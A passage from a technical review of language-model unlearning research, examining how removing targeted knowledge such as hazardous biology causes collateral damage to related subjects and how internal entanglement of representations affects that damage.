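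Other algorithms spread their damage more evenly. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a retain loss and training on mismatched answers. It lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the targeted biology questions by 6 points and its MMLU score by 13.3, so it harmed general knowledge more than the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

Li and colleagues also tried using CUT to remove knowledge of three school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B, with textbooks as the forget text, and tested the model on a closely related subject each time.

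| Subject to forget | Accuracy before | After | Related subject | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 | 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 | 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 | 36.8 |
| Law | 56.7 | 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 32.4 |

The model had little mathematical ability to lose, since its score of 34.6% was only 9.6 points better than guessing. It lost about 11% of its margin over guessing in mathematics, 43% in econometrics and 84% in jurisprudence. The same algorithm can therefore be fairly selective for one pair of subjects and hardly selective for another.

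### One hundred forget sets

Measuring how much the damage depends on the choice of target requires testing many targets. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own outputs.

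The main measure is the perplexity of a text after unlearning divided by its perplexity before. For Llama under gradient ascent, the average ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same cluster and 2.42 on passages from the other nine clusters. The logarithms of these ratios are the increases in loss, about 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9 nats. Loss on text about unrelated subjects therefore rose more than half as much as loss on the forget set. Retraining without 50 Wikipedia passages would presumably change almost nothing in the other clusters, so nearly all of the increase there is collateral damage.

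Perplexity can rise without any loss of facts, for example if a model becomes worse at predicting style. Su and colleagues therefore tested whether facts were lost by asking the same Llama models multiple-choice questions they wrote about the passages. The perplexity ratios in this check are slightly lower than those above.

| Questions about | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
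|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| The same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell in the same order, but the drops were modest for such large changes in perplexity. The model still answered more than half of the forget-set questions correctly. Accuracy fell almost as much in other clusters as in the same cluster, so most of the collateral damage in this check looks like a general decline, with only a small additional loss close to the target.

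Gradient ascent had no retain term in these runs to limit the damage. Few developers would use it this way, so its figures are best read as a bad case. It raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set almost thirteenfold.

NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects. Across both models, they multiplied the perplexity of the forget set by between 1.05 and 1.65, and the damage elsewhere was smaller still. It is tempting to conclude that these methods are more selective, but a ratio of 1.05 means that the loss on the forget set rose by only about 0.05 nats. A method that forgets almost nothing will damage almost nothing. To compare methods fairly, one has to divide the damage by the forgetting achieved, and Su and colleagues define a ratio that does this:

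$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}\right) \text{ on other text}}{\log\left(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}\right) \text{ on the forget set}}.$$

A value of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the other text was damaged as much as the target. The averages for Llama under gradient ascent correspond to roughly 0.8 within the cluster and 0.5 outside it. In all six combinations of model and algorithm, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller in the rest of its cluster and smallest in other clusters, so this ordering is more reliable than any of the individual sizes.

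The averages hide differences between subjects. Some forget sets did more damage to other clusters, and some clusters were more easily damaged, whatever the target. Su and colleagues tried to predict these differences before unlearning. They trained regression models to estimate $\rho$ for a pair of texts, one to forget and one to keep, from 80 features such as passage length, vocabulary variety and the distance between the two texts in an embedding space. The features did not include gradients or anything else from the unlearned model.

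On subjects not seen in training, the best of three regression methods explained between 53% and 87% of the variance in $\rho$, depending on the model and algorithm. On a tenth subject, held out completely, the range was 58% to 89%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best regression method in each case. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one method explained 75% of the variance on the tenth subject and another only 26%. The paper also reports rank correlations for UNDIAL that are hard to reconcile, with 0.86 to 0.90 across both models in one place and 0.59 for Llama in another, apparently under the same test procedure.

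Distance between the two texts was the most useful single feature for predicting damage, which was smaller when the texts were farther apart. For Llama under NPO, predictions from distance alone had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the actual damage, compared with 0.56 for predictions from all 80 features. A developer could use such predictions to decide which subjects to test first, or to reject a forget set that looks likely to cause wide damage.

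What else is lost seems harder to predict for single examples than for whole sets of passages, since Zhao and colleagues' forecasts were weaker for individual TOFU questions. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) still found the general tendency in single examples. After unlearning, the model's answers changed more for retained examples that were closer to the forget set in its own representation space.

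### Damage at a thousand distances from WMDP

Clusters divide the retained knowledge into only two groups, near and far. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) uses a much finer scale of distance from WMDP's biology questions. Its program works in four steps.

1. A language model names the main topic of each question, which gives 584 different topics, such as anthrax or gene drives.
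2. A search program ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic.
3. A language model extracts facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the difference in accuracy at each distance shows how far the damage spreads.

The resulting test has 352,961 questions. For the topic "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include those on influenza A and the H3N2 strain. Rhinoviruses rank between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250th and 500th. Most articles beyond the 500th are unrelated, such as one on a European air-defence project.

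Rinberg and colleagues checked the scale by asking paid participants on a crowdsourcing site to pick the closer of two articles. People picked correctly 85% to 97% of the time when one article was among the ten closest and the other was distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant. The scale is therefore reliable for broad bands of distance but not for neighbouring ranks.

They then tested eight publicly released versions of Llama-3-8B, each unlearned with a different method. The methods included gradient difference, RMU, ELM and TAR, which trains a model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. All eight versions lost the most accuracy near the target, and nearly all did better as distance from it increased. ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance, while gradient difference and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. An earlier evaluation of the same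 models using MMLU had reported minimal loss, so the general test missed the damage here too.

ELM produced nearly identical curves in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which suggests that the spread of damage depends more on the method than on the model. The evidence is thinner for RMU, which the list of additional runs includes only for Zephyr-7B, and the other six methods were tested only on Llama.

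Accuracy on the test also depended on when training stopped. RMU's fell steadily over eight checkpoints, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered. Two developers who use the same method but stop at different times could release models with quite different side effects.

The losses at long distances should be interpreted with some caution, because unlearning targeted all 584 topics at once while the test measures distance from one topic at a time. An article that ranks 400th for anthrax may rank third for smallpox. Rinberg and colleagues count such an article at both distances, and each question appears at nearly eight distances on average. Some of the damage they record at long distances is therefore to articles close to another topic. Damage probably falls more steeply with distance from the nearest target than their curves show.

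### Why the neighbours kept so much

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did very badly on WMDP's own questions but much better on RippleBench questions about the closest topics, and even on differently worded questions about the same topic. They call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular phrasings but leave the underlying concepts largely in place, so a low WMDP score makes unlearning look more successful than it is.

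The suggestion that a model may have unlearned only the exact items used in training is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the results. RMU's standard forget set for biology contains the research papers behind WMDP's questions, not the questions themselves, yet RMU still lowers accuracy on those questions. Its suppression must therefore extend beyond exact wording, at least to other statements of the same material.

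Another possible explanation is the retain set. RMU's usual retain set, Wikitext, comes from Wikipedia, and so does every RippleBench question. If the released models were trained with Wikitext, the retain term may have protected the kind of fact that the neighbouring questions ask about. Questions based on textbooks or research papers could test this.

Two features of the test could also distort the size of the gap:

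- **Answer positions.** The correct answer is B or C in 82% of RippleBench questions. A model that always chose C would score 44%, although it knew nothing. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this cancels out because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions, but it cancels out only if unlearning leaves a model's preference for particular letters unchanged.
- **The measure of distance.** The gap is considerably smaller when they arrange the questions by cosine similarity instead of rank. Ranking also places some odd articles close to a topic. Among the seven closest to "Agent Orange", the herbicide, are a music album and the blood orange.

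Unusually easy or badly written questions close to the target probably do not explain the results either. In the human study, people who saw the extracted facts answered 71% to 76% of the questions correctly, while those who did not see them answered 46% to 48% correctly. This difference was stable across distances from the target.

Whether the gap is a failure depends on what the developer meant to remove. Most of Wikipedia's content on anthrax is ordinary medicine and history, and a model should arguably still be able to name the bacterium after unlearning. The gap is a failure only for neighbouring facts that would help someone do harm, and RippleBench does not separate those from the rest.

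### Forgetting too much and too little

A model can thus unintentionally lose introductory virology yet keep facts closely related to the target. Both can happen because the forgotten knowledge has no sharp boundary. An unlearning algorithm is given a collection of texts, not a definition of the dangerous subject, and it affects any prompt that resembles those texts in ways the model detects, such as technical vocabulary. It can therefore affect a harmless question that uses many of the same terms and miss a dangerous one written in plain words.

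Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argue that the usual benchmarks miss such cases because their forget and retain questions are too different from each other. Real questions often belong to both groups. Their example is asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can serve as a weapon. It isn't obvious how a well-unlearned model should answer.

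One of their tests joins two questions in a single prompt. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the first question is what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, and the second is the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*, an unrelated series of novels. An ideal model would answer the second question as well as it does when the question appears alone. The unlearned models gave significantly less correct information about the retained subject. For methods that change hidden states, one likely reason is that attention carries the disturbed hidden states of the first question into the processing of the second.

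Another test replaces wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with terms that are frequent in the forget text. In one abstract-algebra question with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6, the 2 becomes "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The correct answer is still 4, and the question is now easier for anyone who knows that the answer must be a number. Some of the unlearned models nevertheless answered such questions wrongly or at random.

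This damage differs from the losses in virology because the model can still do the algebra. It answers the original question, but one word in the prompt stops it from doing so. Standard MMLU algebra questions don't contain the names of viral enzymes, so they can't detect the problem. The same sensitivity to terms would also explain some cases of insufficient unlearning, such as Liao and colleagues' finding that a model gave information in Spanish that it had apparently unlearned in English.

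Hu and colleagues prepared texts for briefly retraining unlearned models to see whether the forgotten knowledge had survived. The texts do not contain the answers to the forgotten questions. For WMDP, they range from closely related material to general college biology to Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin used as filler. Across the whole benchmark, existing methods did much worse than on the original tests, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. Many of the apparent advances may therefore be improvements only on tests that separate the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be kept.

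### Searching for holes

Fixed tests can only detect damage in the areas they cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) created new questions for each forget set by taking keywords from the forget text and having a language model turn them into harmless open-ended questions. For instance, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then removed invalid questions and any that the forget text could help to answer.

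GPT-4o mini rated the models' replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible reply. RMU targeted biology in Zephyr-7B. The other three methods ran on Mistral-7B with 50 examples of harmful requests about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

| Method | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Share rated 1 after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% | 0.585 | 0.574 |
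| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| LLMU | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% | 0.535 | 0.512 |
| NPO with retain loss | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% | 0.535 | 0.536 |

Before unlearning, none of these replies received the lowest rating. After RMU, nearly half did, while the MMLU score changed by only about one point out of 100. The results differ partly because MMLU requires only a letter, while an open-ended question requires a coherent reply. RMU disturbs the model's hidden states, which makes coherent replies difficult on topics near its target. The RMU figure is a rough estimate because only 105 of the 1,000 questions remained after filtering. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that RMU leaves ordinary biology intact.

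TruthfulQA scores rose for the three methods on Mistral-7B. But the 817 TruthfulQA questions were also their retain set, so the improvement is not evidence that other knowledge was preserved.

Ko and colleagues also searched for failures in less obvious places by using reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that an unlearned model would answer badly. The reward was highest for valid questions that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and other terms encouraged variety. They kept the questions that received the maximum reward, then removed invalid ones and near-duplicates. For RMU, 98.7% of the questions found this way received a reply with the lowest rating.

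The 75 questions in the final set were chosen because the model had already failed on them, so a failure rate close to 100% was almost guaranteed. That result shows that RMU causes such failures and that an automated search can find them, but not how common they are. The 45.7% is a better measure of their frequency because the choice of those questions did not depend on the unlearned model's replies, though it applies only to questions built around keywords from the forget text.

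The questions from the search still give examples of what can go wrong. A model unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL penalty answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here". A model unlearned with LLMU answered a question about healthy teeth with a sentence about raw fish. Its replies were often fluent but irrelevant, as one would expect from training on mismatched answers.

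The methods caused failures in different subjects. RMU's were almost all in virology, vaccines and related fields, so the search did not have to go far from the target to find them. For the other three methods, the search turned up failures in cooking, history, folklore and everyday advice. The RMU result fits the narrow damage in Li and colleagues' subject scores, but the methods are not directly comparable here because the searches began from different questions and ran on different models.

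The final stage of forgetting can account for much of the damage. After 600 steps of LLMU, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to two of the 50 examples in the forget set (4%), and only 0.6% of its replies to the adjacent questions had the lowest rating. After 740 steps it gave no harmful answers, but the share of lowest ratings rose to 38.5%. A developer who could tolerate the two failures could have stopped at 600 steps and avoided nearly all of the measured damage to adjacent knowledge. The MT-Bench conversation score also fell between steps 600 and 740, from 6.3 to 5.1.

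These results come from training low-rank adapters. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with all the weights trainable, answers to the adjacent questions received the lowest rating 24.2% of the time, averaged over three runs. The decline appeared with all three judge models, so it does not depend on a single judge. But the runs varied widely, so the results for one unlearned model may not predict those for another well.

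### Trying to fill the holes

Once the holes are known, an obvious remedy is to train the model on them. Ko and colleagues did this with the LLMU model, using either ordinary training on good answers or a KL penalty to bring the outputs back towards those of the original model. They then searched for holes again.

| Model | Harmful answers on the forget set | Adjacent questions rated 1 | Newly found questions rated 1 |
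|---|---|---|---|
| After LLMU | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| After ordinary training on the holes | 10% | 0% | 65.5% |
| After KL training on the holes | 90% | 0% | 15.0% |

Both repairs worked on the adjacent questions, which were among the training examples. The KL version came closest to restoring the model's general knowledge, since even a new search found few bad replies. But it also brought back nine in ten of the harmful answers, which the model could hardly have relearned from the harmless questions used in training. Ordinary training brought back fewer harmful answers but left more gaps in the model's general knowledge.

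The alternative is to add the holes to the retain set and start again from the original model. Ko and colleagues repeated this three times, stopping each run when the harmful answers had disappeared. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest rating went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then up to 65.2% and down to 27.6%. Each new search still found plenty of holes, with between 87% and 95% of its questions receiving the lowest rating. (These are again questions selected for failure.)

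Even the questions in the retain set were only partly protected. After the first repetition, the average rating on 600 of them rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. The retain set stayed at 817 questions, so each addition displaced TruthfulQA questions that had been protecting something else. A much larger retain set might work better, but the experiment shows that adding a few hundred known failures to the set is not a dependable way to prevent others.

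### Distance does not identify the cause

Comparing a model before and after unlearning can show that the algorithm caused a loss, but not why one subject lost more than another, because subjects close to the forget set usually resemble it in several ways at once. Virology shares concepts, technical terms and probably many training documents with WMDP's hazardous biology, and the Wikitext retain set may also protect virology poorly. Any of these could have caused virology's drop from 52.4% to 22.9%.

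The experiments described here do not establish that entanglement inside the model causes the damage, though it is a natural explanation. Su and colleagues can predict damage from the distance between two texts in an embedding space, but texts that are close together tend to share words and sources as well as hidden states. Accurate predictions therefore don't show which kind of similarity causes the damage. Some facts may also be easier to lose because the model had learned them less well, regardless of how they relate to the target.

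The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is that the retain set covers too little, more retained text should help. If the subjects depend on the same weights and hidden states, extra text may only make the algorithm trade one loss for another, which could explain why the repairs failed. To test this, an experimenter needs to apply the same unlearning algorithm to models that learned the same facts with different degrees of entanglement, and compare the damage.

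## Experiments that vary entanglement

The easiest way to vary entanglement is to keep one trained model and give it different forget sets, some well separated from the retained data inside the model and others mixed in with it. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, did this with image classifiers. (This is a different Zhao from the one behind *Loss is Not Behavior*.)

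### One model, several forget sets

Their measure uses the vector $\phi$ that a classifier computes for each training image just before its last layer. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ be the mean vectors of the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$, and $\mu$ the mean over all the images. The entanglement score is

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\|\phi_j - \mu_F\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_F - \mu\|^2\right)}.$$

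The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own mean, and the denominator measures how far apart the two means are. For two equally large groups of points on a line, each with a variance of 1 and with means at $-2$ and $2$, the score is $2/4 = 0.5$. If the means are instead at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the groups overlap heavily and the score is $2/0.25 = 8$.

Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by how far their vectors were from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the set of most distant images scored about 310, and two sets from further down the ranking scored about 1,077 and 1,612.

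They compared each unlearned model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test images with that of a retrained model. For each group of images, they subtracted the gap in accuracy from 1, then multiplied the three results. For instance, gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points give $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$. Every algorithm scored lower on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one. Methods that train the model on wrong labels did especially badly. If a forget image and a retained image have similar vectors, teaching the model a wrong label for one tends to make it mislabel the other, much as the overlap rule predicts.

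However, different forget sets contain different images, so they can also differ in other ways, such as memorisation, which is how much likelier a model is to classify an image correctly if it was trained on that image. The average memorisation score on CIFAR-10 was 0.08 in the least entangled set, 0.13 in the middle one and 0.39 in the most entangled. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that most algorithms perform worse on memorised images, so memorisation could explain part of the result.

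The extra memorisation in the most entangled set cannot explain why the wrong-label methods failed there. Those methods did better on highly memorised images, so it should have helped them. Something else about that set hurt them, and entanglement is the obvious candidate. But these experiments used image classifiers, not language models, and a stricter test would keep the forget set the same and change the model.

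### Training six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues ran that test on language models in September 2026. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set is biology, which makes up 3.7% of the tokens. The retain set is everything else except the adjacent articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences.

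The models differ in how much of their training used selective gradient masking (SGTM). Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed this technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* to collect a subject's knowledge in a few chosen weights, which a developer can then set to zero. Wybitul and colleagues leave those weights in place because they want to separate the knowledge, not remove it.

Before training, they reserve a small biology subnetwork in each of the model's 16 layers, consisting of one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward units out of 4,096. During a masked training step, the treatment of a passage depends on its subject:

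1. **Biology passages** run through the whole model as usual, and backpropagation computes the gradient for every weight. The algorithm then sets the gradient to zero everywhere outside the biology subnetwork, so only the subnetwork learns from the passage.
2. **A random tenth of the other passages** run through the model with the biology subnetwork switched off. The remaining weights learn to predict this text without its help. The subnetwork itself learns nothing, since no gradient reaches it.
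3. **The other nine tenths** train all the weights in the ordinary way.

Biology passages still use the general weights for things like grammar but cannot change them. The random tenth is meant to keep the general weights from becoming dependent on the subnetwork.

SGTM is a variant of gradient routing, an earlier technique that blocked gradients at the activations. This also altered the gradients for weights further back in the network, and still let some biology-like text change weights outside the reserved group. SGTM computes the full gradient, then discards the unwanted part.

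The share of masked steps controls the degree of separation. Training used masking on 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of steps, depending on the model. Ordinary training came first, so the 60% model trained normally for about 3,900 of its 9,689 steps and then switched to masking.

Scattering the masked steps throughout training would not have given such a graded series, because of an effect called absorption. Once a subnetwork has begun to specialise in biology, it also learns much of the unlabelled biology. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some weights reserved for Spanish. Spanish stories they had deliberately left unlabelled still mostly updated the reserved weights. Even a small share of masked steps, spread out from the beginning, could therefore have separated biology strongly.

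### Measuring the separation

To check that masking had worked, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 test passages from each of the three groups of articles. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over each passage and scaled each average to length 1, which gave one cloud of points per group. Then they compared the clouds in three ways.

The first measure is Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score. It measures the distance between two groups only by their means, so the score can be high even when the groups are easy to tell apart. If one group formed a ring around the other, for example, their means would coincide and the score would be infinite.

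Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing individual points. With $k$ a similarity that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(f, f')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, f)],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are random retain points and $f$ and $f'$ random forget points. It is zero if the two groups have the same distribution and grows as points become more similar to their own group than to the other.

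The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. To compute it, Wybitul and colleagues project both clouds onto a random line, pair the points in order along the line and average the squared gaps. They repeat this for 512 lines and take the mean.

By all three measures, biology moved away from the retained subjects as the share of masked steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the suite consists of three fairly entangled models and three fairly separated ones rather than six evenly spaced ones. As a control, they also measured the separation between retained and adjacent articles, which masking treats alike. This separation grew too, but only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect that absorption contributed to this growth as well, since articles on medicine contain a lot of unlabelled biology.

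All three measures describe hidden states at the end of the network. Two subjects could be well separated there and still share weights or processing in earlier layers, so the measures capture only part of entanglement.

### The cost of forgetting biology

Wybitul and colleagues then used three algorithms to make each model unlearn biology, without specifying which weights SGTM had reserved. Two of the algorithms, weighted gradient ascent and RMU, are steering methods. Their weighted gradient ascent is close to plain gradient ascent. With their exponent of $\alpha = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.2 keeps 85% of its full weight, whereas with Wang and colleagues' $\alpha = 5$ it keeps almost none.

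The third algorithm, weight-divergence regularisation, is not a steering method, because its loss contains no forget text. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values $\theta_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = -\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_\theta\right] - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}.$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The second term rewards any change in the weights, and the first preserves only the knowledge that the retain set uses. The model forgets biology because nothing in the loss preserves it.

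For each model and algorithm, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds and kept the best trade-offs between forgetting and damage. They compared the models at equal forgetting, defined as a rise of 0.4 nats in the loss on biology. The table shows how many times greater the damage was to the model without masking than to the three most separated models.

| Algorithm | Extra loss on retained subjects | Extra loss on adjacent subjects |
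|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times | Same order, overlapping errors |

Weighted gradient ascent gave the most convincing result. The model without masking lost the most knowledge outside the target at every level of forgetting, and the six models fell into the same two groups as in the separation measurements. The adjacent subjects showed the same pattern, although the algorithm never trained on them.

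The other results are less clear. Under weight-divergence regularisation, the error ranges overlap on the retained subjects too, so the true effect behind the factor of 1.3 could be small or zero. A weaker effect is plausible here because this algorithm does not follow a gradient from biology text, and so has no particular tendency to change the weights that biology shares with other subjects. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models, although it was in the entangled group on all three measures. RMU also did only about a hundredth as much damage on the retained subjects as weight-divergence regularisation, so even four times that damage would be small. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on adjacent subjects may be too small to detect.

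There is also only one model at each level of masking. The five seeds show how much the result varies between unlearning runs, but not how much it varies between training runs of the same model. The odd behaviour of the 20% model could be an accident of its training.

### What else masking changes

Wybitul and colleagues concede that they cannot change entanglement alone. SGTM changes how a model trains, which may also change other properties that affect unlearning. The text and algorithms are the same for all six models, so differences between forget sets cannot explain the result, though they could have explained the result of the experiment on image classifiers. At least three other explanations remain.

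The most serious is localisation. SGTM is designed to concentrate a subject's knowledge in particular weights, so the separated models probably hold more of their biology in the reserved subnetwork. An unlearning algorithm might then do less damage because the gradient from biology text falls mainly on those few weights, whether or not the hidden states are well separated. If entanglement is defined broadly enough to include shared weights, this is part of the same phenomenon. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the result, because separating hidden states and separating weights are different engineering problems.

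The models may also have learned different amounts of biology. In a fully masked model, labelled biology data can train only a small part of the network. The six models had different losses before unlearning, so Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's change from its own starting loss. Even so, the same rise of 0.4 nats could mean that a model that had learned less biology lost a larger share of it.

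Another possibility is that biology is easier to remove from the general weights of the separated models simply because those weights learned it earlier in training. In the 60% model, the general weights received no updates from biology articles during the last three fifths of training, and Yu and colleagues found that models usually forget most slowly what they learned last.

Some of this could be addressed by training another model in which SGTM reserves the same small subnetwork for a random 3.7% of articles instead of for biology. This would disrupt training equally without separating biology from other knowledge. If that model behaved like the one without masking, the disruption could not be the explanation. Even without this control, the SGTM experiment is the best evidence so far that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage. However, it used small models and a forget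 set that covers a whole science, and hazardous virology is much closer to ordinary virology than biology is to history.

### Separating the hidden states first

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, modified a larger model that was already trained, Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on TOFU. Before unlearning, they trained it to give each forget question a hidden state similar to that of its paraphrase and different from those of retained questions, while also training on the retained answers. This stage had no loss that penalised correct answers to the forget questions. They then ran ordinary SimNPO or NPO.

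Their score is the harmonic mean of model utility and a measure of how far the model has moved towards a retrained one on the forget set.

| Algorithm | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of separation, then 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Separation helped more than using the same number of passes for extra unlearning. However, the preparatory stage itself cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.890 to 0.434, while model utility fell from 0.666 to 0.637. The second stage therefore began with a model that had already lost about half of its ability to complete the target answers, which may partly explain the better score. The experiment supports the entanglement explanation, but less strongly than the six Wikipedia models, which had not been through any unlearning.

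### The same facts in different training text

Developers choose a model's training text but rarely how the model represents a subject. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts using different texts, then applied unlearning to some of the facts. The facts came from TOFU, which describes invented authors, and from a second collection of 862 facts about 100 fictitious people. The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters.

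The researchers used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. For each model, they increased the strength of unlearning step by step and plotted the knowledge it should retain against the knowledge it should forget. The area under this curve is 0.5 if the model loses both at the same rate, and higher if unlearning is selective.

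Some models learned a fact from one sentence and others from three paraphrases. Unlearning was harder when the facts to forget had three wordings and easier when the facts to keep had them. Extra practice alone could explain this, because three wordings give the model three training texts per fact instead of one. It does not so easily explain why unlearning also improved when *all* the facts had three wordings. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more structured way, though they did not examine the models' internals.

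The arrangement of facts in a passage had a larger effect. When each training text contained a single fact, the area was generally around 0.6 or more. When the models learned from biographical paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the area fell to nearly 0.5 in all but one setting, so unlearning was hardly selective. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better than removing one fact and keeping the rest.

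The most informative comparison varied only the wording of the paragraphs, keeping the facts, people and forget set the same. One version combined several facts in a sentence, such as a man's birth year, birthplace and job, while the other gave each fact its own sentence. Unlearning was substantially more selective with the second version in both models reported for this test.

Their explanation is that interwoven wording ties the facts together in the model, perhaps by making the representation of a person's name carry all of them. A simpler possibility is that the effect of unlearning carries over better to a familiar format. The texts used for unlearning and testing each describe one fact, so they look more like the separate sentences than the interwoven ones. Measuring hidden states in the two models would help decide between these explanations.

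The facts in these experiments came from fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. If the pattern holds for pretraining, it would make hazardous biology harder to remove, because research papers and textbooks mix dangerous details with ordinary science. A developer could in principle rewrite such text before training, but would have to know in advance what somebody will want removed.

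### Which facts leak

A fact can also be entangled with other facts in the forget set. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether such connections help a fact to survive unlearning. They drew one network of the people, places and things in the Harry Potter books and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010, linking two names when they appear together in the source text. A prompt's score depends on the names in it:

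$$\text{score} = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions the name $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry once and a minor character two links away scores $1 + 0.72 = 1.72$, or 0.72 if Harry is removed. The formula doesn't use the model's internals, so it measures how well connected the names in a prompt are in the source text, and only indirectly how the model stores the fact.

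The experiment used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and 1,200 prompts for each subject. Before unlearning, prompts with higher scores drew more factual answers, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's method, which trains the model on generic substitutes, the correlations were still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, so well-connected facts leaked more than others. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the correlations were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, at $-0.14$ to $-0.25$, so well-connected facts leaked less than others.

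Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method affects shared weights. Generic substitutes change the answer but leave the underlying associations in place, so a prompt full of familiar names can still activate them. Gradient ascent targets each fact directly. A well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so targeting any of those damages it again.

This is plausible and fits the overlap rule, but the negative correlations are weak, and the score accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in answers. Gradient ascent may also affect how a model responds to the names themselves. Central characters' names appear throughout the forget text, so training could teach a model to respond badly to any prompt that contains several of them, much as the name of a viral enzyme disrupted answers to algebra questions in Hu and colleagues' tests.

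To show that the connections are causal, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores. The table gives the average share of factual content in the answers.

| Change to the prompt | After generic substitutes | After gradient ascent with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

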